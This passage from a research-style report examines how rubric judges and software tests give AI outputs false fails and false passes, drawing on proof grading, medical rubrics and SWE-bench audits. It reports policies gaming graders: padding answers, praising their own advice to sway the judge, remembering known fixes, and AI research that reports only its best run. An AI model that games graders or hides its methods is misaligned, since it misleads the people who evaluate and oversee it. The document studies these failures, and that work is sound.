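| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |

The strict prompt lowered every judge's average score by roughly a third of a point. That made o3 too harsh, but it brought the other two closer to the experts because they had been too generous. The researchers concluded that stronger judges can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. The differences in error are small, about 0.1 points, and all three judges ranked the proofs of a given problem slightly less accurately under the strict prompt.

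The prompt's wording may also explain why o3 under-scored when it had only the marking scheme. That prompt told o3 to follow the scheme exactly, so this row differs from the last one in its instructions as well as its documents.

None of this shows how often a judge marks down a valid proof for using an unexpected method. The published results break errors down by judge, by the model that wrote the proof and by branch of mathematics, but not by whether the proof followed the reference. The closest evidence comes from ProofGrader, the final system, which takes the median of five o3 gradings made with the flexible prompt. It scored 12.2% of proofs more than one point too low. The researchers read 50 proofs on which it disagreed substantially with the experts, and they attributed the low scores to penalizing a false start before a correct proof, deducting twice for one flaw, and deducting points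 for unjustified trivial steps. They did not mention unfamiliar methods, which suggests that these were not a leading cause of low scores.

However, this check compares ProofGrader with experts who used the same schemes. If a scheme led both to undervalue a valid method, they would agree and the check would miss the error. The schemes seem to have influenced the experts. When o3 graded with a newly generated scheme instead of the one the experts had used, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, or to 1.20 if o3 had written the new scheme itself.

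### Matching each proof to a known solution

The pairing proof would get a fair grade under a scheme based on a pairing proof. For *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) therefore collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. In their system, Gemini 2.5 Pro groups solutions that share the same main ideas and finds the group closest to the proof being graded. The model then breaks a solution from that group into steps, distributes 7 points among them and grades the proof.

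They tested this on model-written proofs of problems from two 2025 olympiads and of 90 problems from earlier International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. The average errors, in points out of 7, were:

| Grading method | 2025 olympiads | Shortlist problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With a matched solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With a matched solution and a rubric made from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
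| The same, with points for reaching equivalent milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the rubric. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test a rubric made from a solution chosen without matching, so their results don't show how much the matching contributed.

Matching works only if someone has already posted a similar solution. The system compares the proof's main steps with those of each known solution and picks the solution with the most matching steps in a row from the start. It breaks ties by the largest number of shared steps in the same order, and then by position in the list. It must choose one of the known groups, so it assigns a proof that shares no main step with any of them to the first group in the list.

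The grading prompt has four rules for such cases:

- An alternative main step must provide an equivalent insight into the problem's structure.
- The steps that depend on it must still be valid.
- It must not contradict key facts in the reference solution.
- The student must develop it completely, because an incomplete alternative earns nothing even if its central idea is right.

If the forum had only induction proofs, a judge could reasonably reject the pairing proof under the rule about equivalent insight, because induction passes from one case to the next while pairing uses the symmetry of the whole sum. The rule about completeness also treats unfinished work unequally. A student who follows the reference solution and omits a small part of a main step can lose as little as half a point, but the student who forgot the case of odd n would get no points for the pairing argument.

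The rule about contradictions is sound if the reference is correct, since two true statements can't contradict each other. However, the prompt for sorting forum posts keeps solution attempts that may be wrong, and the grading prompt describes the reference as guaranteed correct. An error in a forum post could then count against a correct proof.

In practice, every version of the grader gave 6 or 7 points to the proofs of shortlist problems that human graders had marked correct, including the version with no reference. Any valid but unusual proofs among them must have scored well too, though nobody counted them. Judges had much more trouble with partial credit. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably judge progress on an approach it can't complete itself, even if it can solve the problem another way. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and graded all of the shortlist proofs, so the judge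 was exactly as capable as the model it evaluated.

### The alternative-approach rule in training

Qu and colleagues used a version of the rule from ProofGrader to train QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively cheap model, applied the schemes during training.

They compared five grading prompts on 438 human-graded proofs. They first subtracted each problem's average score, because their training method uses only the differences between attempts at the same problem. The judge's average error was 1.43 points with the flexible prompt adapted from Ma and colleagues and 1.21 with a strict variant. They chose the strict variant because its error was the lowest of the five.

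The strict variant keeps the instruction to map a different valid method onto equivalent checkpoints. But it also instructs the judge to "auto-penalize" omitted steps, whereas the flexible prompt forbids doing so when the proof's method doesn't need the step. The strict variant also drops the sentence that forbids deductions for using different lemmas. A judge that followed the strict instructions on both mapping and omitted steps would map the argument about columns to the inductive step, then deduct for the missing base case and hypothesis, leaving the pairing proof with 5 points.

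As with the criterion that requires SUM, this deduction would push the policy toward induction whenever its attempts at a problem included complete proofs of both kinds.

The accuracy test was unlikely to reveal this drawback. The 438 proofs came from MathArena, a public collection of graded proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues also used MathArena, and found so many proofs with a score of zero that they discarded most of those to balance their data. When most proofs fail, a harsh judge looks accurate and has few valid alternatives to mark down.

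Training with rubric rewards still raised QED-Nano's score on the problems from Ma and colleagues, from 33.3% after an initial stage of imitating a larger model's proofs to 44.9%. A human reviewer agreed with the automated grades on most of the proofs in a sample. QED-Nano was much weaker than the model that wrote the schemes, so the reference methods were probably good ones for it to learn. Qu and colleagues compared the two prompts only as graders, so they did not test whether the strict one narrowed the range of methods that QED-Nano used.

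### A live link that failed a cell comparison

False fails also occur when a program compares an answer with a reference file. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a task to audit and fix a workbook that models a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. The instructions list "hardcoded values that should be formulas" among the errors to look for. One cell contained the typed number 0.053. The evaluated model replaced it with a link to the debt schedule, where a cell adds 0.018 and 0.035 to get the same rate.

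The reference workbook still has the typed number. For this task, the benchmark's program compares formulas, so it counted the link as an unwanted change. All 21 cells that the reference changes were correct in the submission, but 46 of the other 4,436 cells didn't match, so the workbook failed.

Hasanbeig and colleagues had also generated a rubric for the task. Its most heavily weighted criterion was to use formulas, or equivalent live links, instead of duplicated typed numbers. The judge gave the submission full marks. The judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the three evaluated models, so there was little or no capability gap in this case.

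The link can't have caused the failure alone, because the pass mark of 99.8% of the preserved cells allows 8 mismatches and there were 46. The paper traces only one of these in detail, and some of the others may be real faults that the rubric missed. Still, the program counted a valid edit, of a kind the task had asked for, as an error.

Comparing values would have avoided this mistake, since both cells show 0.053. But it would also have passed a workbook in which the model left every typed number in place, as long as the figures were right. The rubric's criterion works better than either comparison because it accepts any formula with the property the user wants. The rubric's author had to know about that property, but didn't have to predict which cell a solver would link to. Software tests can also enforce one implementation, much as the formula comparison did.

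### Telling judges to accept alternatives

For complete proofs and a strong judge, the evidence mostly supports the idea that one more sentence in the prompt, telling the judge to accept any valid alternative, is enough to prevent false fails. The flexible prompt gave o3 its lowest error and removed nearly all of its average under-scoring.

But a judge that accepts alternatives has to tell valid ones from invalid ones without a list of steps to compare them with. Ma and colleagues found that judges are weak at this. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 over-scored poor proofs by 1.7 points on average. On problems it could barely solve itself, it over-scored by 1.4 points. It gave one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem 7 points without these documents. With them, it gave the proof 1 point because it detected that an inequality central to the argument fails in some cases.

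A judge with a reference solution has a similar problem when a proof takes an unfamiliar route. The reference gives it the right final answer and some facts that must hold, but the judge can't check the argument against it step by step. ProofGrader had both documents and the flexible prompt, which told it to accept alternatives, and it still gave too much credit to some elaborate but invalid arguments. In one, Gemini built a proof around a specially defined height function but never showed that the paths in its construction don't cross, which the proof needed. An instruction to accept alternatives can therefore reduce false fails but add false passes.

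Letting the judge accept valid solutions that the rubric omits moves the difficulty from the rubric's author to the judge. This is often an improvement, because checking a written solution is usually easier than imagining it in advance, and the judge has to check only the methods that solvers actually use. But if the judge can't follow the evaluated model's proof, permission to accept it doesn't help. The judge can then trust the proof, reject it or fall back on the rubric, but can't check whether the proof is valid.

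Training runs grade so many answers that they need cheap judges, and one such judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded more accurately under the strict prompt. Developers who choose a prompt by its average accuracy may therefore give up some tolerance for new methods, as Qu and colleagues did.

### Formal proof checkers

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can verify a proof by a new method without a grader who understands that method. An author writes the theorem in a formal language, the solver writes a proof in the same language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The program would accept the induction proof, the pairing proof, or a valid proof by a method that no mathematician had ever seen. It checks only whether the theorem has been proved, and it is just as reliable when the solver is far more capable than the author.

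The author still has to state the right theorem. In Lean's main mathematical library, the standard range of length n runs from 0 to n − 1. An author who forgets this may ask for a proof that 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) equals n(n + 1)/2, which is false for n = 1, and then every correct solution to the intended problem fails. An author who accidentally adds a condition that no number can satisfy, such as requiring a natural number to be less than zero, makes the theorem trivially true, and a one-line proof passes without addressing the intended problem. A misstated theorem can therefore cause both kinds of rubric failure, although a single theorem is much easier to review than a long list of criteria.

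Ma and colleagues chose to grade proofs written in ordinary language because people mostly teach and communicate mathematics that way. They also considered automatic translation into formal language too brittle in 2025. Better translation tools would allow formal checking of more proofs, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A formal checker gives no partial credit, so the proof that omitted odd n would fail. It can also only grade a task if the task's author can write down everything that matters in a formal language, which rules out much of the work graded with rubrics.

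## Errors that no criterion targets

A formal proof checker rejects an invalid step even if nobody has made that mistake before. A judge with a rubric looks for the things the rubric's author listed, so a serious error elsewhere in the answer may not lower the score.

### Missing facts and added errors

Suppose the tenant who wants to contest an eviction notice has ten days to reply. An answer that gives seven days, two weeks or a month fails the criterion "gives the ten-day deadline". The rubric's author didn't have to predict these wrong numbers, because each one replaces the right one. But an answer could give the right deadline and then add that a tenant who has replied doesn't need to attend the hearing. If no criterion covers the hearing, the answer loses no points for this false advice, though a tenant who follows it could lose the case.

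A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something. An absence criterion penalizes a defect or requires the answer to leave something out. Most questions have a limited number of important points, so an author can cover many of them with presence criteria. But an answer can add an unlimited number of false, irrelevant or dangerous things. The tenant's rubric penalizes advice to stop paying rent. Its author could also penalize advice to skip the hearing, change the locks or ignore letters from the court, but the rubric would still miss plenty of other bad advice.

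In the limewater example from Rezaei and colleagues, the irrelevant remark about acid and the false claim that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky were both additions, so the answer lost none of the 9 points for them. Rezaei and colleagues observe that rubrics written before training tend to describe the qualities an author wants more than those the author doesn't want. They also mention that other researchers found a policy that had learned during training to claim its advice was the most relevant, which often persuaded the judge. Someone writing criteria about carbon dioxide would be unlikely to think of penalizing such self-praise.

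A rubric author can cover all false statements with a single criterion, such as "the answer contains no incorrect statements". The judge then has to find the errors without being told where to look, just as it would without a rubric. How well the criterion works therefore depends on the judge's own knowledge of the subject.

### Training on rubrics that mostly reward content

If extra content can earn points and extra errors usually lose none, training should produce longer answers with more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it separately on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using model-generated rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they ran training once with rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with rewards from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. Their reference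 panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

To measure judge error, the researchers checked at regular intervals which criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit on, and calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run and from 63% to 75% over the science run. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

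To find faults in the rubrics themselves, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with those of the base model (the same model before this training), once with the rubric and once without. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it.

On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. On 304 of these, the majority chose the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the base model when judging without it. The opposite happened on only 8.

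Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose criteria played no part in the training. The average ratings were:

| Quality | RubricHub questions, before training | After | HealthBench, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
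| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the RubricHub questions, only completeness improved. Conciseness fell the most, which a reader who wants a thorough answer may not mind. The fall in factual correctness is more serious. The judges' instructions define a rating of 5 as one or two incorrect claims and a 3 as three or four, so the average answer went from about two incorrect claims to between two and three.

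The "rubric-free" ratings still used some general criteria. The judges had no question-specific criteria, but their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and required them to count false claims. The instructions also required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable advice for medical questions, but it favors the base model's shorter answers, and different instructions might have produced a smaller majority.

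Judge error made the decline worse. The overall rating on medical questions fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The better judge prevented more than half of the decline in each subject. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

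### What the rubrics paid for

To explain the remaining decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. They counted a criterion as an absence criterion if it forbade something or if it required the judge to check that the answer's claims were true. The policy improved on some kinds of criterion much more than on others:

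| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Makes no false claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

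The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. The only decline was on criteria that required leaving something out. The rubric covered these errors, but avoiding them added so little to the score that the policy could lose points there and still score much higher overall.

The rubrics tested accuracy more than the 90% figure suggests. Nearly half of the weight was on specific facts, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer that gets this fact wrong fails the criterion. But the rubrics mostly lacked a penalty for false claims about anything else.

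The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through the run, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, with each claim about as reliable as before. If an answer grew from 10 claims with 1 error to 20 claims with 2 errors, its rubric score could rise, because the rubric rewards some of the new true claims and usually doesn't penalize the new false one.

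This matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an agent sacrifices the attributes its proxy leaves out. But Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for the cause as correlational. They did not train a second policy on the same rubrics with more weight on absence criteria, which would have tested the explanation directly.

HealthBench is no substitute for that experiment. Its criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and the two ways of judging disagreed less often there. Among the 718 HealthBench prompts without a tie, the majority switched from the trained policy to the base model on 33%, compared with 70% for the RubricHub questions. However, the same policy, trained on RubricHub, wrote both sets of answers, so the more balanced rubrics affected the panel's scoring but not the policy's training.

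The HealthBench results also show how hard it is to tell which score is right. Mahmoud and colleagues treat a late drop in the HealthBench score under the weak judge, from 0.293 to 0.277, as confirmation that the policy got worse. Under the strong judge, the score rose from 0.21 to about 0.31, while the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell slightly. The strong-judge run improved the policy on those questions if the HealthBench score is a good measure of quality, but if the ratings without a rubric are better, HealthBench misses the same kinds of errors as the training rubrics.

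Human experts could have settled this, but models made all the comparisons. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about individual rubric criteria roughly as often as human graders agree with each other, but Mahmoud and colleagues report no similar check on the ratings made without a rubric. Having three models on the panel helps less than having three independent judges would, because models often make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI in research, cites a panel of nine model judges whose votes were worth about two independent ones.

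Mahmoud and colleagues also used the weak judge to train two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions. For both, the share of new credit that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the 7-billion-parameter policy. This result concerns only judge error. The researchers did not compare the larger policies' answers with and without a rubric, so it is unknown whether omitted criteria did more or less harm with larger policies. They also did only one training run per setting, so some differences between runs may be due to chance.

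This damage came from ordinary faults such as padding and false medical claims, so it did not require a capability gap. A weak policy may even be more prone to these faults, since a model that knows little medicine soon runs out of true things to add.

### Putting errors into graded answers

Researchers can test whether a rubric covers a defect by adding it to an answer and grading the answer again. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general requests. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences or added irrelevant ones.

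*RubricRobustness* concludes that judges reliably caught reversed meaning but often failed to penalize irrelevant filler. Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply, and the slope of the score against the amount of damage was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Padding had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score fell by even a quarter. Padding has less effect because it leaves in place all the facts that presence criteria require, whereas reversing a sentence removes the required fact.

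Reversing whole sentences is a crude change, however. A more realistic error might change one number in an otherwise good answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 kinds of medical error, including wrong doses, invented studies and failure to send a patient to hospital. The model o3 wrote the original answers. A smaller model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, then inserted one error into each copy without seeing the rubric. A program and another model checked that the error was present and that the rest of the answer had hardly changed.

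Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two to a pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or the patient's care. But the rubric score usually stayed the same:

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Answer with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
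| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The last column shows how noisy the grading is. Adding an error rarely improves an answer, so in most of these cases the judge probably gave different verdicts on the same content or the inserted text happened to satisfy a criterion. Some of the 31.1% in the first row must also be due to chance. HealthBench Professional did worst and has the shortest rubrics, with about 2 criteria per question compared with 11 for HealthBench.

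The rubrics were much better at catching some errors than others. These are the HealthBench results for seven of the 13 kinds:

| Inserted error | Original scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 72.8% | 23.6% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Missing step or warning | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% |
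| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% |

Physicians writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will almost certainly require the answer to recommend urgent care, so an answer that tells the patient to wait fails that criterion. But o3's answers are long and may mention several drugs. A rubric author has no reason to write a criterion for the dose of each drug a model might mention, so a wrong dose may go unpenalized.

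Judge error accounts for some of the equal scores. Farrow and colleagues regraded a second set of HealthBench pairs with other judges, and equal scores fell from 59.9% of pairs with GPT-4.1 to 51.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.0% with GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 also gave the answer with the error the higher score in 17.2% of pairs, more often than the other judges did. No judge scored the original answer higher in more than half of the pairs.

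Another experiment tested whether rubrics need specific criteria to separate a correct answer from a deceptively similar wrong one. Farrow and colleagues graded such pairs of answers to 195 questions with very detailed rubrics, and the two answers tied on 3.6% of the questions. After the researchers removed every criterion that checked a specific fact, the answers tied on 39%. The model that wrote the detailed rubrics had an advantage that most rubric authors don't have, because it had seen the research abstract from which the correct answer came. Even so, the wrong answer scored higher under the detailed rubrics on 19% of the questions.

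Catch-all criteria did not make up for missing specific ones. HealthBench has some general criteria that many questions share. Two judges agreed on whether an answer met one of these 71–82% of the time, compared with 88–91% for criteria written for one question. The general criteria were also worse at separating an original answer from its damaged copy, doing only slightly better than chance.

Farrow and colleagues found that the rubrics caught fewer errors in answers from models that score higher on HealthBench. The original answer outscored the version with inserted errors in 46.7% of pairs when OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, wrote the answer, but in only 30.8% when o3 did. The same model inserted the errors in both cases, so the difference does not mean that o3's own mistakes are harder to catch. Length explains about 35–43% of the differences between answer models, because o3's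 answers were more than twice as long and errors in long answers went uncaught more often. The researchers don't know what explains the rest.

### Errors that authors could not recognize

A rubric author who saw a dose a hundred times too high in an output would immediately recognize the error and could add a criterion for it. Errors that the author would not recognize are harder to address, because reading the outputs would not reveal them.

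Nearly all the errors in these experiments were recognizable. Readers can tell when a sentence is off topic, and clinicians agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds mattered. Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that breaks an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. In 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time, so the information needed to detect most of these errors was available online. The program also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were false.

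People can fail to notice an error that they are able to recognize. Rezaei and colleagues missed the false claim about limewater, but a chemist could correct them in one sentence. Human reviewers of scientific papers also overlook many errors. In one trial cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Most of the reviewers would presumably have accepted that these were errors if someone had pointed them out.

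Models that review papers without a rubric, by contrast, can miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Omissions are hard to notice without a list of what a paper should contain, because there is no false statement on the page to react to. Presence criteria are good at catching omissions, so a rubric and a free reading of the whole answer should catch partly different errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is hard to say how useful these reviews would be in practice.

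Some errors leave no trace in the work that the judge sees. A model might run an experiment 20 times and report only the best result, in a paper that reads like an honest one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written research in which auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, close to guessing on a balanced set. With records of how the AI system had done the work, they were right 81.5% of the time. An expert could recognize these faults only with access to the records, so better criteria for the manuscript alone would not have helped much.

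First Proof, a public challenge of ten difficult mathematics problems, provides a case closer to an unrecognizable error. OpenAI published its model's attempts in February 2026 and at first believed that the proof for problem 2 was probably correct. It concluded that the proof was wrong after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026). Scientific American reported that experts began questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organizers released the answers, and that proper vetting would take days. The people who first assessed the proof of problem 2 examined it and missed the error, but others recognized it, and the published accounts do not mention a rubric.

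*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such cases will become more common in AI-generated research. One reason is that models may make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, which reviewers have less practice spotting. Another is that training on human feedback makes work look correct to human judges. Suppose a model's papers contain 50 errors that reviewers usually notice and 50 that they usually miss. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and 10% of the others, 5 noticeable errors and 45 hidden ones remain. The total falls by half, but 90% of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers usually miss. The paper argues that training is likely to have this effect but does not measure how often it does.

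None of these studies documents a case in which a frontier model's error passed the rubric and the rubric's author still could not recognize it after reading the answer. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because a more capable expert, a formal check or a failed experiment would have to show that the answer was wrong. An author who accepted the correction could then add a criterion for that error, but would be no more likely to recognize the next one.

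## What audits of software tests show about both failures

False fails and false passes are hard to count on the same rubrics because every verdict depends on a judge. Coding benchmarks avoid that problem by running tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a reported issue, such as a bug, that a developer fixed with a pull request, which is a proposed code change that maintainers accept or refuse. The evaluated model receives the report and the old code and writes its own change, called a patch. The patched code must then pass every test in a hidden set. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others, called regression tests, check that everything else still works.

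Hidden tests therefore resemble a rubric scored under the all-or-nothing rule. The criteria are fixed in advance, and a developer wrote most of them to confirm one known fix. But a program decides whether a patch meets them, so there is no judge error. If a valid patch fails, the tests or the task description are usually at fault.

Tests differ from rubrics in ways that limit the comparison. A judge can read "uses the SUM function" generously and credit an equivalent formula, but a test that calls a function by name can't credit an equivalent function with a different name. Tests also measure little of qualities such as readable code or clear documentation, which a rubric can at least include. And rubric authors write criteria to grade unfamiliar answers, whereas these developers were checking their own work. Audits of tests can show how criteria built around one solution go wrong, but their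 error rates don't carry over to rubrics. The audits also don't show that the models were better programmers than the people who wrote the tests.

### Tests that reject working fixes

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 with no major problems as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500 tasks, with at least six engineers per task. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

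One of the flawed tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool in the pylint project that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests begin by importing a function with that name, which does not appear in the complaint. A model's patch could read the type hints correctly and draw the right diagram, but still fail the tests because its helper was called `read_type_hint`.

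This criterion requires a particular method, like those in the proof-marking schemes, but there is no judge to recognize when the model's helper does the same job as the developer's.

Another task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues with one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

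The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject valid patches can cause repeated failure, so flawed tasks were bound to be common in this sample. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, likewise treat the audit as informative about how tests go wrong, but say an estimate for the full benchmark would need a representative sample. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. o3 could reliably solve the 362 tasks outside the audit, so their tests can be passed, but they might still reject a valid patch that differs from o3's.

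*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check all 500 tasks. Each model read a task's description and tests, but not the developer's fix, and assessed whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The study flagged a task as overspecified only if both models found that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On 206 tasks whose status was known from human audits or agents' results, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks may be lower.

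The pair flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one flagged task, a date-entry form in the web framework Django crashed when someone submitted a huge year. According to the bug report, the form only needs to stop crashing. But the test requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0", so it rejects a patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates.

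### A broken benchmark with high scores

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing those tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so any broken tasks among them would raise both figures.

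OpenAI sorted the problems into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the description leaves open, as the pylint test does.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or point to the wrong behavior. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space, but the test requires two.

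The engineers and the pipeline disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that passed the tests.

The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. A model that passed every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

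This can happen because a broken task can still be solved. Low-coverage tests make a task easier, and a model can pass an overly strict test if it happens to make the same choice as the developer, which the surrounding code often suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the unflagged tasks.

A model can also match the developer's choice because it has seen the fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered from Django's release notes roughly when the parameter was added. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that one model's SWE-Bench Pro score fell from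 87.1% to 73.0% when it could no longer look up known fixes. The Pro score therefore reflects both programming ability and knowledge of the developers' fixes, and overly strict tests make that knowledge more useful.

### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for errors in patches that had already passed. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-5 write additional tests in stages:

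1. It wrote new tests from the issue, the developer's fix and the existing tests.
2. It added tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run yet.
3. It wrote deliberately wrong versions of the developer's fix. When one of these passed all the tests so far, it wrote a test to catch it.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped from first place to fifth, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

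One task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developer's fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail if a project's settings gave the password as a number. A maintainer would probably want the conversion, because without it a site with a numeric password could no longer open its database program, though one could argue that the new test for them is too strict because the request doesn't mention numeric passwords.

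Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. Like most of the medical errors that rubrics missed, these are mistakes a knowledgeable reader could recognize once a test had exposed them.

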